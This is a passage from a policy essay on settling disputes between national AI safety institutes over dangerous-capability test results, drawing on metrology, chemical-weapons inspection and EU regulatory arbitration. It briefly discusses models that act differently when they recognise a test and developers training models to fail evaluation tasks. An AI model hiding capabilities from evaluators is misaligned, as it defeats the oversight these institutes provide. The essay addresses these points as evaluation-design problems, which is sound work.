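Laboratories that test steel, blood or drinking water have the same problem, and ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines two terms for it. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures the same thing several times within a short period, using the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing using the same method but their own staff and equipment. By this definition, A and B can't assess the reproducibility of their results until they share a protocol.

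ISO 5725 expresses both as standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. If $s_r$ is the spread within a laboratory and $s_L$ is the extra spread between laboratories, the total is

$$s_R=\sqrt{s_r^2+s_L^2}$$

Two laboratories that follow the method properly should get results within about $2.8\,s_R$ of each other 95% of the time. Suppose trials of a hacking test gave a standard deviation of 2 points within an institute and 3 points between institutes. Then $s_R$ would be about 3.6 points, and two institutes could differ by up to 10 points even if both ran the test properly. An international body could then ignore a gap of 8 points and investigate one of 22. Nobody has published such figures for a dangerous-capability test, though the 2024 pilot showed that a shared method can bring institutes' scores much closer together.

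National metrology institutes, which keep each country's standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, take a different approach. In 1999 the directors of 38 of them signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, named after the international committee that drew it up. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, is the American participant. The institutes may use different methods, but they regularly measure the same object, such as a weight that travels from one laboratory to the next, and compare their answers with a reference value, usually some kind of average. An institute's degree of equivalence is its distance from that value, together with the uncertainty of the distance:

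$$d_i=x_i-x_{\text{ref}},\qquad U(d_i)=2\sqrt{u^2(x_i)+u^2(x_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the institute's result, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value, and each $u$ is a standard uncertainty. Doubling gives a range with roughly 95% coverage. This formula for $U$ assumes that the institute's own result did not contribute to the reference value.

The Network could do the same with a frozen open-weight model. Suppose the other members' results give a reference value of 54%, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. A gets 58% and B gets 46%, and each claims a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points (a margin of 5). Then $U$ is about 5.4 points for both. A's degree of equivalence is $+4\pm5.4$, which is consistent with the reference value. B's is $-8\pm5.4$, which is inconsistent with it, so B has either made a mistake or overstated its test's precision.

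Under the metrologists' arrangement, an institute that can't explain a deviation like B's must either withdraw that measurement service or declare a larger uncertainty. B would have to widen its margin from 5 points to nearly 8. If it later scored a disputed model at 43%, its range would be 35% to 51% instead of 38% to 48%. B could then no longer report that the model was below the 50% threshold, which would remove much of its conflict with A without anyone having to make a ruling.

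The metrologists also guard against pressure to conform. When the institute running a comparison sees an odd result, it asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic without saying whether the result is too high or too low, or by how much. The laboratory can then correct a real error without being able to adjust its answer towards everyone else's.

However, a weight behaves much the same in every well-run laboratory, while an institute may be good at getting results from one model and bad at getting them from another. B's deviation on the reference model might not carry over to the disputed one, so the Network would need to use several recent reference models. The reference value also comes from the institutes' own results, so if they all miss something, the value will be wrong even though their degrees of equivalence are excellent.

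### Blind spots, known tests and old tests

A common protocol makes that danger worse. If the agreed scaffold can't bring out an ability, neither A nor B will find it, and an international body may treat their matching reports as strong evidence even though the second adds very little. Shared tasks carry the same risk, as with the misnamed file in the Network's third joint exercise. A standard test may also be easier for a model to recognise. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may have recognised the test even if its output never mentions it.

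Governments can reduce this risk by making the protocol a minimum. Both institutes run the common test, and then each can run any other tests it likes. This would leave room for tailored assessment, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) favours because people use AI in too many ways for one approach to suit them all.

But letting the institutes run their own tests as well can bring the conflict back. Suppose A and B both score a model at 45% on the common test, and then the model breaks into a defended network in A's own test. The protocol should state beforehand how to treat such a result. A reasonable rule is that it counts if B can reproduce it. A can give B its scaffold and logs, and B can watch the attack work. Reproducing the attack is much easier than showing that no scaffold would have worked.

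Another weakness of a published test is that developers can train for it. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that a NIST draft applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation: when a measure becomes a target, it can cease to be a good measure. Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks, but under a capability trigger they would want low ones. A developer could train its model to fail or refuse the kinds of tasks in the protocol while leaving it just as able to do similar harm in other ways. Similarly, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars carried software that could recognise the official laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. The EU has since added a test on ordinary roads alongside the laboratory test.

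The institutes can publish the method and keep the tasks private. NIST already has a testing programme that withholds its data from developers, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Under a common protocol, the developer would first freeze the model, and the institutes would then draw tasks at random from a secret pool. They should all run the same sample, because if each drew its own 100 tasks, their scores could differ by as much as 14 points by chance alone. A developer that knows the format can still train for it even if the tasks are private, which is another reason to let institutes also run tests of their own choosing.

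Protocols also go out of date, probably faster than governments can revise them. The Network took 20 months from its founding to finish guidance on one of the simpler kinds of test. A token budget that is ample for today's models may cut off next year's models while they are still making progress, and a scaffold can become outdated just as quickly. In both cases, an old protocol tends to understate what new models can do.

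Governments could schedule a revision of the test every six months, say, and let technical staff change budgets and scaffolds without renegotiating the whole agreement. The threshold would need resetting each time, because 50% on the new test doesn't indicate the same capability as 50% on the old one. To reset it, the institutes would run both versions on the same frozen models. If models that score 50% on the old test score about 38% on the new one, the threshold would move to 38%.

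The governments would still need a way to adopt revisions they disagree about. If every member has to consent, a single government can keep an outdated test in force, and it may want to if the update would push its own companies' models over the threshold. If a majority is enough, some governments will have to accept findings from a test they voted against. Agreeing on the method beforehand prevents many arguments about individual models, but it can't work for long unless someone has the authority to change the method.

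## The case for letting a neutral panel or the international body decide

Governments could authorize one body to update the common test and rule on disputes about individual models. The argument is that when two parties with a stake in the result disagree, someone without a stake must be able to end the dispute.

Joint re-tests and common protocols work only while both institutes cooperate. If either stops cooperating, the dispute stays open, which usually suits one side. Suppose a company in B's country plans to release the disputed model in March. B's government can get its way by prolonging the talks until then, unless a rule suspends the release during a dispute, in which case the delay favors A's government. A panel with a deadline would keep either government from gaining by stalling.

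A government may also find it easier to accept a neutral panel's ruling against it than to concede to a rival. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In two-party treaties, the states nearly always inspected each other and used inspectors from an international institution only 5% of the time, compared with 47% in treaties with many members. The researchers argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The figures show which inspectors negotiators chose, but not whether neutral findings ended more disputes.

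Several AI policy authors want an international agency that tests or inspects AI projects itself. The idea of a panel that settles disagreements between national regulators comes mainly from other fields.

### Choices in designing a panel

Governments would have to choose the panel's members. The Network has eight members besides Britain and the United States, with staff who know how to test models. But most of the eight are allies of both countries, and some may depend on Britain or the United States for access to new models. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one panelist, and those two choose a chair. If each nominee votes for the side that named them, the chair's vote decides the case. Governments could instead approve a long list of experts before any dispute, draw the panel from it by lot, and let each side strike out a few names.

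A panel that only reads the two institutes' files can work quickly and doesn't need access to the model. It can spot a scoring error or notice that B's token budget ran out, but it can't learn anything that neither institute recorded. A panel that runs its own test can, although the result may not settle the disagreement. If the model scores 52% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 10 points, so its true success rate could be on either side of the 50% threshold. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks. In a close case, the panel will have to use its judgement even after testing.

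To test a closed model, the panel needs the developer's cooperation or an order from the developer's government. It could repeat most of A's and B's tests by sending prompts and reading the answers. With the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the panel could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and find out what a thief could do with it. Governments are unlikely to let the weights leave the country, so the panel would probably have to travel to where they are kept. The US Senate set a similar limit when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, requiring that samples from American sites be analyzed in the United States to protect manufacturers' secrets.

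A's finding may also rest on classified evidence, such as secret tasks about pathogens or an intelligence report that criminals have already used the model. A few panel members with security clearance could read this evidence and tell the others how much weight it deserves. Both B and the other panel members would have to take their word for it.

The voting procedure can change the verdict. Suppose the threshold is "can attack a defended network without human help", and the model has crossed it only if A's high score is sound and the test tasks resemble a defended network. Three members vote as follows:

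| | Is A's score sound? | Do the tasks resemble a defended network? | Has the model crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions separately and combines the answers, it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, but if it votes only on the conclusion, it finds that the model has not. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Governments should choose the procedure before a dispute, because once one begins, everyone will know which procedure favours them. Separate votes have the advantage of showing the institutes where the panel thinks they went wrong.

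Finally, the panel's finding could bind governments, only advise them, or take effect unless they agree to overturn it. Members of the World Trade Organization adopt a panel's report unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. This made rulings hard to block until December 2019, when the organisation's appeal body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. Losing governments could then shelve a ruling by appealing. Even a binding panel can therefore be weakened if a government can block appointments to it.

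### Proposals for an international AI agency

The most detailed proposals are two versions of a draft treaty by authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ operations (individual calculations) and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

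Under Article XIII, the agency may require tests of models that developers have trained within the treaty's limits. Its own officials run the tests, at its facilities or on computers it monitors. Other governments may learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results. They don't get access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees.

Central testing would produce one official result instead of two, but Article XIII contains no procedure for a national institute to challenge that result or submit its own. A government that distrusted the agency would have only the summary to go on. The stated purpose of the tests is to inform decisions about whether to revise the treaty's limits, which mostly concern computing power and research, rather than to rule on a particular model. The power to stop a model is in Article IV, which lets the agency pause training if monitoring indicates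 "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", though the draft doesn't define "worrisome".

Article XIII would also exclude most of the models that national institutes test today. It covers models that developers train, or train further, under the treaty's limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of the 2023 model GPT-4 at $2\times10^{25}$ operations, which is 20 times the limit. If A and B disagreed about a pre-treaty model of that size, Article XIII wouldn't apply unless someone trained it further.

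A government could try the dispute process in Article XI. It notifies the other government of its concern and informs the agency. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify the situation. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the complaining government can ask the agency's Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council can request documents, hold closed technical sessions and ask for recommendations. It has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it decides by majority.

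This process is mainly for complaints that a government has broken the treaty. A could perhaps bring its dispute with B as an "ambiguous situation", which Article XI also covers. But under Article XI the Council can impose restrictions or call for sanctions only if it finds a violation, and B may not have committed one, since a model can be legal to train and still turn out to be dangerous. The article also sets no deadline for the Council's decision and no rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

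In the other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of Articles XI and XIII but changes who decides. The Council starts with only the United States and China as members. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run of between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations in writing before it can start, so either side can prevent it. Once training has started, the technical body can order a pause, but either government can veto the order and let training continue. If American and Chinese findings conflict, no neutral party can break the tie.

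Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think any agreement has to reflect the two countries' power. Their treaty would let governments take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI development, ranging from sabotage to military strikes as a last resort, so they set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before acting. This may be the strongest reason to have a decider at all, since a government that thinks a rival's model could kill everyone is unlikely to wait through months of joint testing.

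*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would give national institutes more power. The institutes would test large models during development, and governments would have to pause a model that the institutes judged too risky. The institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results, because some may get deep access only to models from their own country. But the proposal doesn't cover conflicting results, and its wording is ambiguous. It requires that institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which suggests that A's doubts alone could stop it, but it also requires governments to act "if AISIs determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that A would need B to agree.

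Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency out of the Network and the AI summits. It would set common standards, check that companies and governments follow them, and perhaps in time send its own auditors to run tests in data centres. Those tests would give the agency its own evidence when two institutes disagreed.

### Chemical weapons samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to produce findings that hostile governments will struggle to reject. When a government asks it to investigate an alleged chemical attack, its Director-General must send a team within 24 hours or explain the delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the team to send a first report within 24 hours of arriving, a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and a final report within 30 days of returning.

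Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, samples that need analysis away from the inspected site must go to at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW. The OPCW's secretariat compiles the results and describes each laboratory's equipment and methods. If the report still contains uncertainties, the Director-General asks the inspected government to clarify them, and if that fails, refers the matter to the Executive Council, which is made up of governments. The convention's annex has no specific rule for when two laboratories disagree, such as sending a sample to a third. The procedure makes a conflict less likely and easier to examine, but leaves the decision to the Council.

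The OPCW uses procedure to make the laboratories trustworthy, even though each is based in a particular country. In March 2026, it listed 29 of them for environmental samples, in 24 states (OPCW, 2026). OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that they must keep passing proficiency tests, and that a laboratory that fails one stops receiving real samples. The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories work on which case, which makes it harder for a government to put pressure on them.

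This procedure withstood a serious challenge in 2018, after someone poisoned former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) recounts that two laboratories confirmed the victims' exposure and two others found the chemical in environmental samples. The results matched Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia then named one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland, which was unprecedented. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW answered that it had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. It could explain the apparent conflict because it knew what was in the control.

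An AI agency could copy this. It could test national institutes on models with known abilities, including some it had trained to hide a skill, and approve the institutes that found the hidden skills. In a dispute, it could send the disputed model and an unlabelled control model to two approved institutes from uninvolved countries. If an institute missed a known skill in the control, the agency would have reason to doubt any low score that institute gave the disputed model.

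The comparison with chemical inspection works better for test scores than for their interpretation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

### Medicines in the European Union

European medicines regulators have a procedure that ends in a binding decision. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries can ask one national regulator to write the main assessment. The others then approve it or object, and they may object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. An objection starts the following process:

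| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The national regulators try to agree in a coordination group | 60 days |
| If they fail, a committee of the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion | 60 days |
| The agency forwards the opinion to governments and the European Commission | 15 days |
| The Commission drafts a decision | 15 days |
| The Commission adopts the decision after consulting a committee of governments | 15 days after the consultation ends |
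| National regulators carry out the decision | 30 days |

These limits add up to 195 days, plus the consultation. If the company asks the committee to re-examine its opinion, that can add another 120 days. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the disagreement can concern a medicine's safety, its effectiveness or the quality of the data. EMA's *Questions and answers* describes the same route for disagreements about a major change to a medicine already on sale. An AI panel would need a similar route for disagreements about updated models, because developers update their models often.

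National regulators nominate most of the committee's members, so it has national ties too. If members can't reach a consensus, the majority's view becomes the opinion, and the agency records the minority's view and reasons alongside it. A country that loses must still comply, because EU law binds it and a court can enforce that law. An international AI body would have no such court unless governments created one.

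The procedure also has a rule that would suit AI badly: countries that have already approved the medicine may let the company sell it while the arbitration continues. Each country can usually keep an unapproved medicine out of its pharmacies, but a model that causes harm over the internet can affect countries that have not approved it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

### Food safety and the glyphosate dispute

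EU food law deals with conflicting scientific findings without an adjudicator. Article 30 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002, as adopted, on EUR-Lex) requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to look out for differences between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies. When it finds one, it must contact the other body and share the relevant information. If a substantial disagreement remains with another EU body or a national one, the two must either resolve it or publish a joint document setting out the contested scientific questions and the uncertainties in the data.

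The 2002 text sets no deadline for this. During a later revision of the law, a member of the European Parliament proposed giving the two bodies six months (Paulus, in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*).

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, wrote a joint document in 2023 about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. EFSA had set a safe daily intake of 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, and the BfR put it 1,000 times higher. They disagreed partly over whether a change in the immune cells of mice counted as harm. The document didn't resolve the dispute, but it showed the European Commission what it was about. The Commission banned the chemical from most materials that touch food in December 2024.

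A joint document would help an AI panel too, because A and B may have been answering different questions. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people.

IARC classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer at all, not by how likely they are to do so at the levels people normally encounter. EFSA was advising on whether farmers should go on using glyphosate, so it also worked out how much people could safely consume. Its conclusion concerned glyphosate alone, and it used unpublished studies from manufacturers as well as public evidence. IARC used only publicly available evidence and looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure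 glyphosate.

These differences explain much of the conflict, but the two bodies also read some of the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to a rise in tumours at higher doses. The European reviewers discounted it, partly because the tumour rates were within the usual range for untreated mice. Article 30 didn't oblige EFSA and IARC to write a joint document, since IARC is neither an EU body nor a national one.

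A and B would have the same problem if A had tested the bare model and B the finished product. A panel would have to decide which of the two the threshold applies to before it could decide who was right. Even then, its decision might not end the political argument. In March 2017 the European Chemicals Agency agreed with EFSA that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. EU governments went on arguing until November, when they voted 18 to 9, with one abstention, to renew its approval for five years.

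### Objections to a panel

Few people have both the skills to judge a frontier model and no ties to a developer or government that builds one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, which drives experienced staff away. An AI agency with similar pay would have to recruit people whom the companies could hire at any time and whose knowledge would go out of date within a year or two.

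But a panel needs far fewer people than an inspectorate. A dozen well-paid experts, on leave from universities or uninvolved institutes, might be enough for the few disputes likely to arise each year. They can have some ties, as the chemical laboratories show, provided they have no stake in the model under dispute. The panel's procedures should also make bias easy to detect.

A permanent agency could also come to share the interests of the companies that give it access and may later hire its staff. A mandate to promote AI could add to the problem, because an agency whose success depends partly on wider use of AI has a stake in finding models safe. Belfield wants his proposed agency to have this mandate. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear energy as well as checking how governments use it. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping the panel separate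 from the agency's promotional work, paying for it through fixed contributions, and barring members from working for a developer for some years after they leave.

Governments may also withhold evidence. Both MIRI drafts partly address this by letting the agency refuse a training run if it doesn't get sufficient access to the run's data. A panel could apply the same principle and assume that any test a developer or its government refuses to permit would have gone badly. That works when B's government is hiding signs of danger, but not when A has classified evidence of danger that it can't reveal. If the panel ignores such evidence, it may clear a dangerous model, but if it accepts the evidence unseen, A can win any dispute by claiming to have some.

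The most serious objection is that the panel may split in the same way as its members' governments. If seven members each have an 80% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if three always vote with A and three with B, the seventh member decides every case, and the panel is right only 80% of the time.

A powerful government can also prevent a ruling or close the panel down. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of their mandate, and the investigation closed in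 November.

In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, where no government has a veto, identify attackers itself. Governments designing an AI panel could avoid some of the earlier trouble by giving it a permanent mandate and having members vote in secret. They could also make a case open automatically whenever two institutes report opposite findings, so that no government has to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar automatic trigger for inspections of unusual computer use.

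None of this would force the United States or China to obey a ruling against its own leading company. A ruling could still make defiance harder, because other governments could cite it when they restricted the model in their own markets. If the panel split four to three, those governments could at least learn from its published reasons how uncertain the finding was. But governments would still need to agree on what happens to the model while the panel deliberates, and on which finding counts if it can't reach a decision.

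## The case for a fixed rule when findings conflict

A joint re-test or a panel takes weeks at best, and in the meantime the disputed model is either available or not. If the agreement doesn't say which, the developer can release the model, which amounts to siding with the institute that found no danger. The case for a fixed rule is that governments should make this choice deliberately, by stating in the agreement which finding applies until the re-test or panel settles the dispute.

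A fixed rule has no members, so no government can disable it by blocking appointments. Governments can also accept it before they know whose model will be in dispute, and developers can plan around it. A well-chosen rule may shorten disputes. If a model stays off the market during a dispute, delay costs the developer money, so the developer, which controls access to the model, has a reason to give both institutes what they need. Contract lawyers call this kind of rule a penalty default because it disadvantages the party with the information that others need. If the model is already on sale, however, the developer gains by being slow.

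Nobody seems to have proposed a fixed rule for when national institutes' findings conflict. The nearest thing in AI policy is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which uses opposite rules for starting and pausing a large training run. Either the United States or China can prevent a run from starting, but both must agree to pause one that has started.

### Halting on one finding or on two

Governments could choose between the same two rules for finished models. An either-rule halts a model if at least one institute finds that it has crossed the threshold. A both-rule halts it only if both institutes do.

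Suppose institutes A and B each raise a false alarm on 10% of safe models and miss 30% of dangerous ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real institute. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by A on a model doesn't change the chance that B is wrong about it too.

Under the either-rule, a dangerous model gets through only if both institutes miss it, which happens $0.3\times0.3=9\%$ of the time. The rule halts a safe model if either institute raises a false alarm, which happens $1-0.9\times0.9=19\%$ of the time. Under the both-rule, a dangerous model gets through if either institute misses it, which happens $1-0.7\times0.7=51\%$ of the time. The rule halts a safe model only if both institutes raise a false alarm, which happens $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of the time.

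One institute working alone would miss 30% and wrongly halt 10%. Adding a second institute reduces one of these errors and increases the other, and the rule determines which one is reduced.

Independence is a generous assumption. Two institutes that use similar scaffolds and tasks will tend to miss the same models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses (0 when the misses are independent, 1 when both always miss the same models), the chance that both miss a dangerous model is

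$$0.3^2+\rho\times0.3\times0.7$$

The same formula works for false alarms, with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.3 and 0.7. If both kinds of error are equally correlated, the two rules perform like this:

| Correlation | Either-rule misses | Either-rule wrongly halts | Both-rule misses | Both-rule wrongly halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 19% | 51% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 40.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

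At a correlation of 0.5, the either-rule loses half its advantage over a single institute in catching dangerous models. At 1 it loses all of it, because A and B always report the same thing. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every tool for checking compliance with AI agreements is imperfect, so governments often need to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Two institutes with the same weaknesses can't make up for each other's. The either-rule is therefore worth more if the institutes run some tests of their own alongside any common protocol.

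### The odds after a split result

Now suppose that A and B test 1,000 models, of which 20% are dangerous, and that their errors are independent. Among the 200 dangerous models, exactly one institute will catch the danger in $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$ of cases, or 84 models. Among the 800 safe ones, exactly one institute will raise a false alarm in $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of cases, or 144 models. That makes 228 conflicts, and the model is dangerous in about 37% of them.

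In the notation of Bayes' rule, the same calculation is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{split})=\frac{0.2\times0.42}{0.2\times0.42+0.8\times0.18}\approx0.37$$

So a split result should make an international body more worried than it was before the tests, when the probability was 20%. B's negative finding lowers the probability from the 64% that A's positive finding alone would have given, but it doesn't cancel A's finding, because at these error rates a positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one.

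The two rules treat only these 228 models differently. The either-rule halts all of them, which stops 84 dangerous models but also 144 safe ones. It is the better rule if a wrongful release does more than $144/84$, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a wrongful halt. The harm would easily exceed that threshold if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not if the model might make petty fraud a little easier.

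The assumption that 20% of models are dangerous is the easiest to dispute. If only 5% are dangerous, there are 21 conflicts over dangerous models and 171 over safe ones. A model with a split result then has an 11% chance of being dangerous, and halting it is the better choice only if a wrongful release does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongful halt. Two governments that care equally about safety could prefer different rules because they disagree about how common dangerous models are. As models become more capable, the dangerous share will probably rise, which would strengthen the case for the either-rule.

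If both kinds of error are equally correlated, conflicts become rarer, but the 37% doesn't change. If only the misses are correlated, at 0.5, the conflicts over dangerous models fall from 84 to 42 while the 144 over safe ones remain. The probability of danger is then 23%, and the cost ratio has to exceed 3.4. The institutes would usually both catch a dangerous model or both miss it, so a split result is more likely to be a false alarm.

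Some writers would start with the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should bear it in the testing of AI models in general. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests that would persuade them and the public to pause its development. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. Righetti's assumption fits the both-rule, because A hasn't persuaded even the other institute. Miotti and Wasil's position fits the either-rule, because a developer can hardly claim to have shown that its model is safe while a competent institute reports that it isn't.

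### Release dates and the length of a dispute

The Network's 2024 pilot took up to two months, and developers often leave much less time than that for testing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published one set of findings, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before that deadline. They ran only some of their cybersecurity tests, partly to finish quickly and partly because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

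One of those tests shows how easily they could have disagreed. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. Suppose its true success rate was 10% and the threshold was completing the attack at least once in ten attempts. An institute that ran ten attempts would see no success about 35% of the time. Two institutes testing separately would therefore have reported opposite findings about 45% of the time, even if neither made a mistake, and they would have had four days to resolve the disagreement.

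The American government can get longer access to some models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

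Thirty days would be enough to exchange code and logs, but probably not to run a full joint re-test. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, so the government couldn't use it to hold a model back after the 30 days. A foreign institute might not even see the model in that time. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the resulting framework, which the White House hasn't published, bars developers from sharing models with other governments.

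A proposal from November 2026 would create a longer window. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation that limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days inadequate and argues that the company should stop altogether.

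A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the Network's pilot took, so two institutes that started on the first day might have just enough time to finish a joint re-test. But Amodei's wait covers only a developer's own research. The company could still sell the model on the first day, and if the dispute is about hacking, selling it is the main danger. Governments would have to extend the wait to public release before institutes could use it to settle disputes. A fixed rule has to state what it halts. A model that might help criminals should stay off the market, while one that might speed up AI research beyond control should stay out of the developer's own laboratory too.

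The proposal also offers some evidence about the effects of a halt. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a forecasting group's model of AI progress. In the model, waiting 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. The delays were no longer than this because researchers carried on with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly worse. A developer whose model is halted for two months could do the same, but it would still lose sales and perhaps its lead over competitors.

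Some developers have voluntarily accepted delays of this length. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, Anthropic could schedule that delay, and a halt just before a launch would be more expensive.

### Halts that lapse unless someone confirms them

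A permanent halt based on one institute's finding would be hard for any government to accept, but a provisional halt may be easier. The model would come off the market at the first alarm for a fixed term, say 60 days, and the halt would end automatically unless a joint re-test, a panel or a third institute confirmed the finding by then.

Suppose a third institute, C, has the same error rates as A and B, makes its errors independently, and tests only the models on which they disagree. It will catch 70% of the disputed dangerous models and clear 90% of the disputed safe ones. The either-rule would still halt 19% of safe models at first, but only about 3% would stay halted after C's test. However, the share of dangerous models that reach the market would rise from 9% to about 22%, because C would clear some that A or B had caught. Both error rates would still be lower than with one institute,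 which would miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly halt 10% of safe ones.

Either side could still try to gain by stalling, and a halt without testing only postpones the harm. One remedy is to stop the clock on the halt whenever the developer or its government withholds access, and to end the halt early if A withholds its method.

The cost of a wrongful release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage for every month that people can use it, a 60-day halt on a safe model costs $3 billion, and testers find the right answer within those 60 days. The developer of a dangerous closed model can withdraw it after two months, so a wrongful release costs $2 billion. That is about 0.7 times the cost of a wrongful halt, well below the 1.7 at which halting is worthwhile. If the model is open-weight and attackers keep using their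 copies for two years, a wrongful release costs $24 billion, or eight times as much as a wrongful halt.

On these figures, governments should use the either-rule for open-weight releases and the both-rule for closed models that the developer can withdraw. But the figures assume that damage builds up steadily. Two months would be long enough for someone to steal a closed model's weights or to release a pathogen made with its help, and withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the harm. For thresholds covering harm on that scale, the either-rule makes more sense for closed models as well.

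### Provisional measures in trade law and the AI Act

Trade law has a rule for acting before the science is settled. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires governments to base import restrictions on sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes room for provisional measures. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO’s Agreement*, sets out the four requirements that the organisation's appeal body has drawn from it:

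1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

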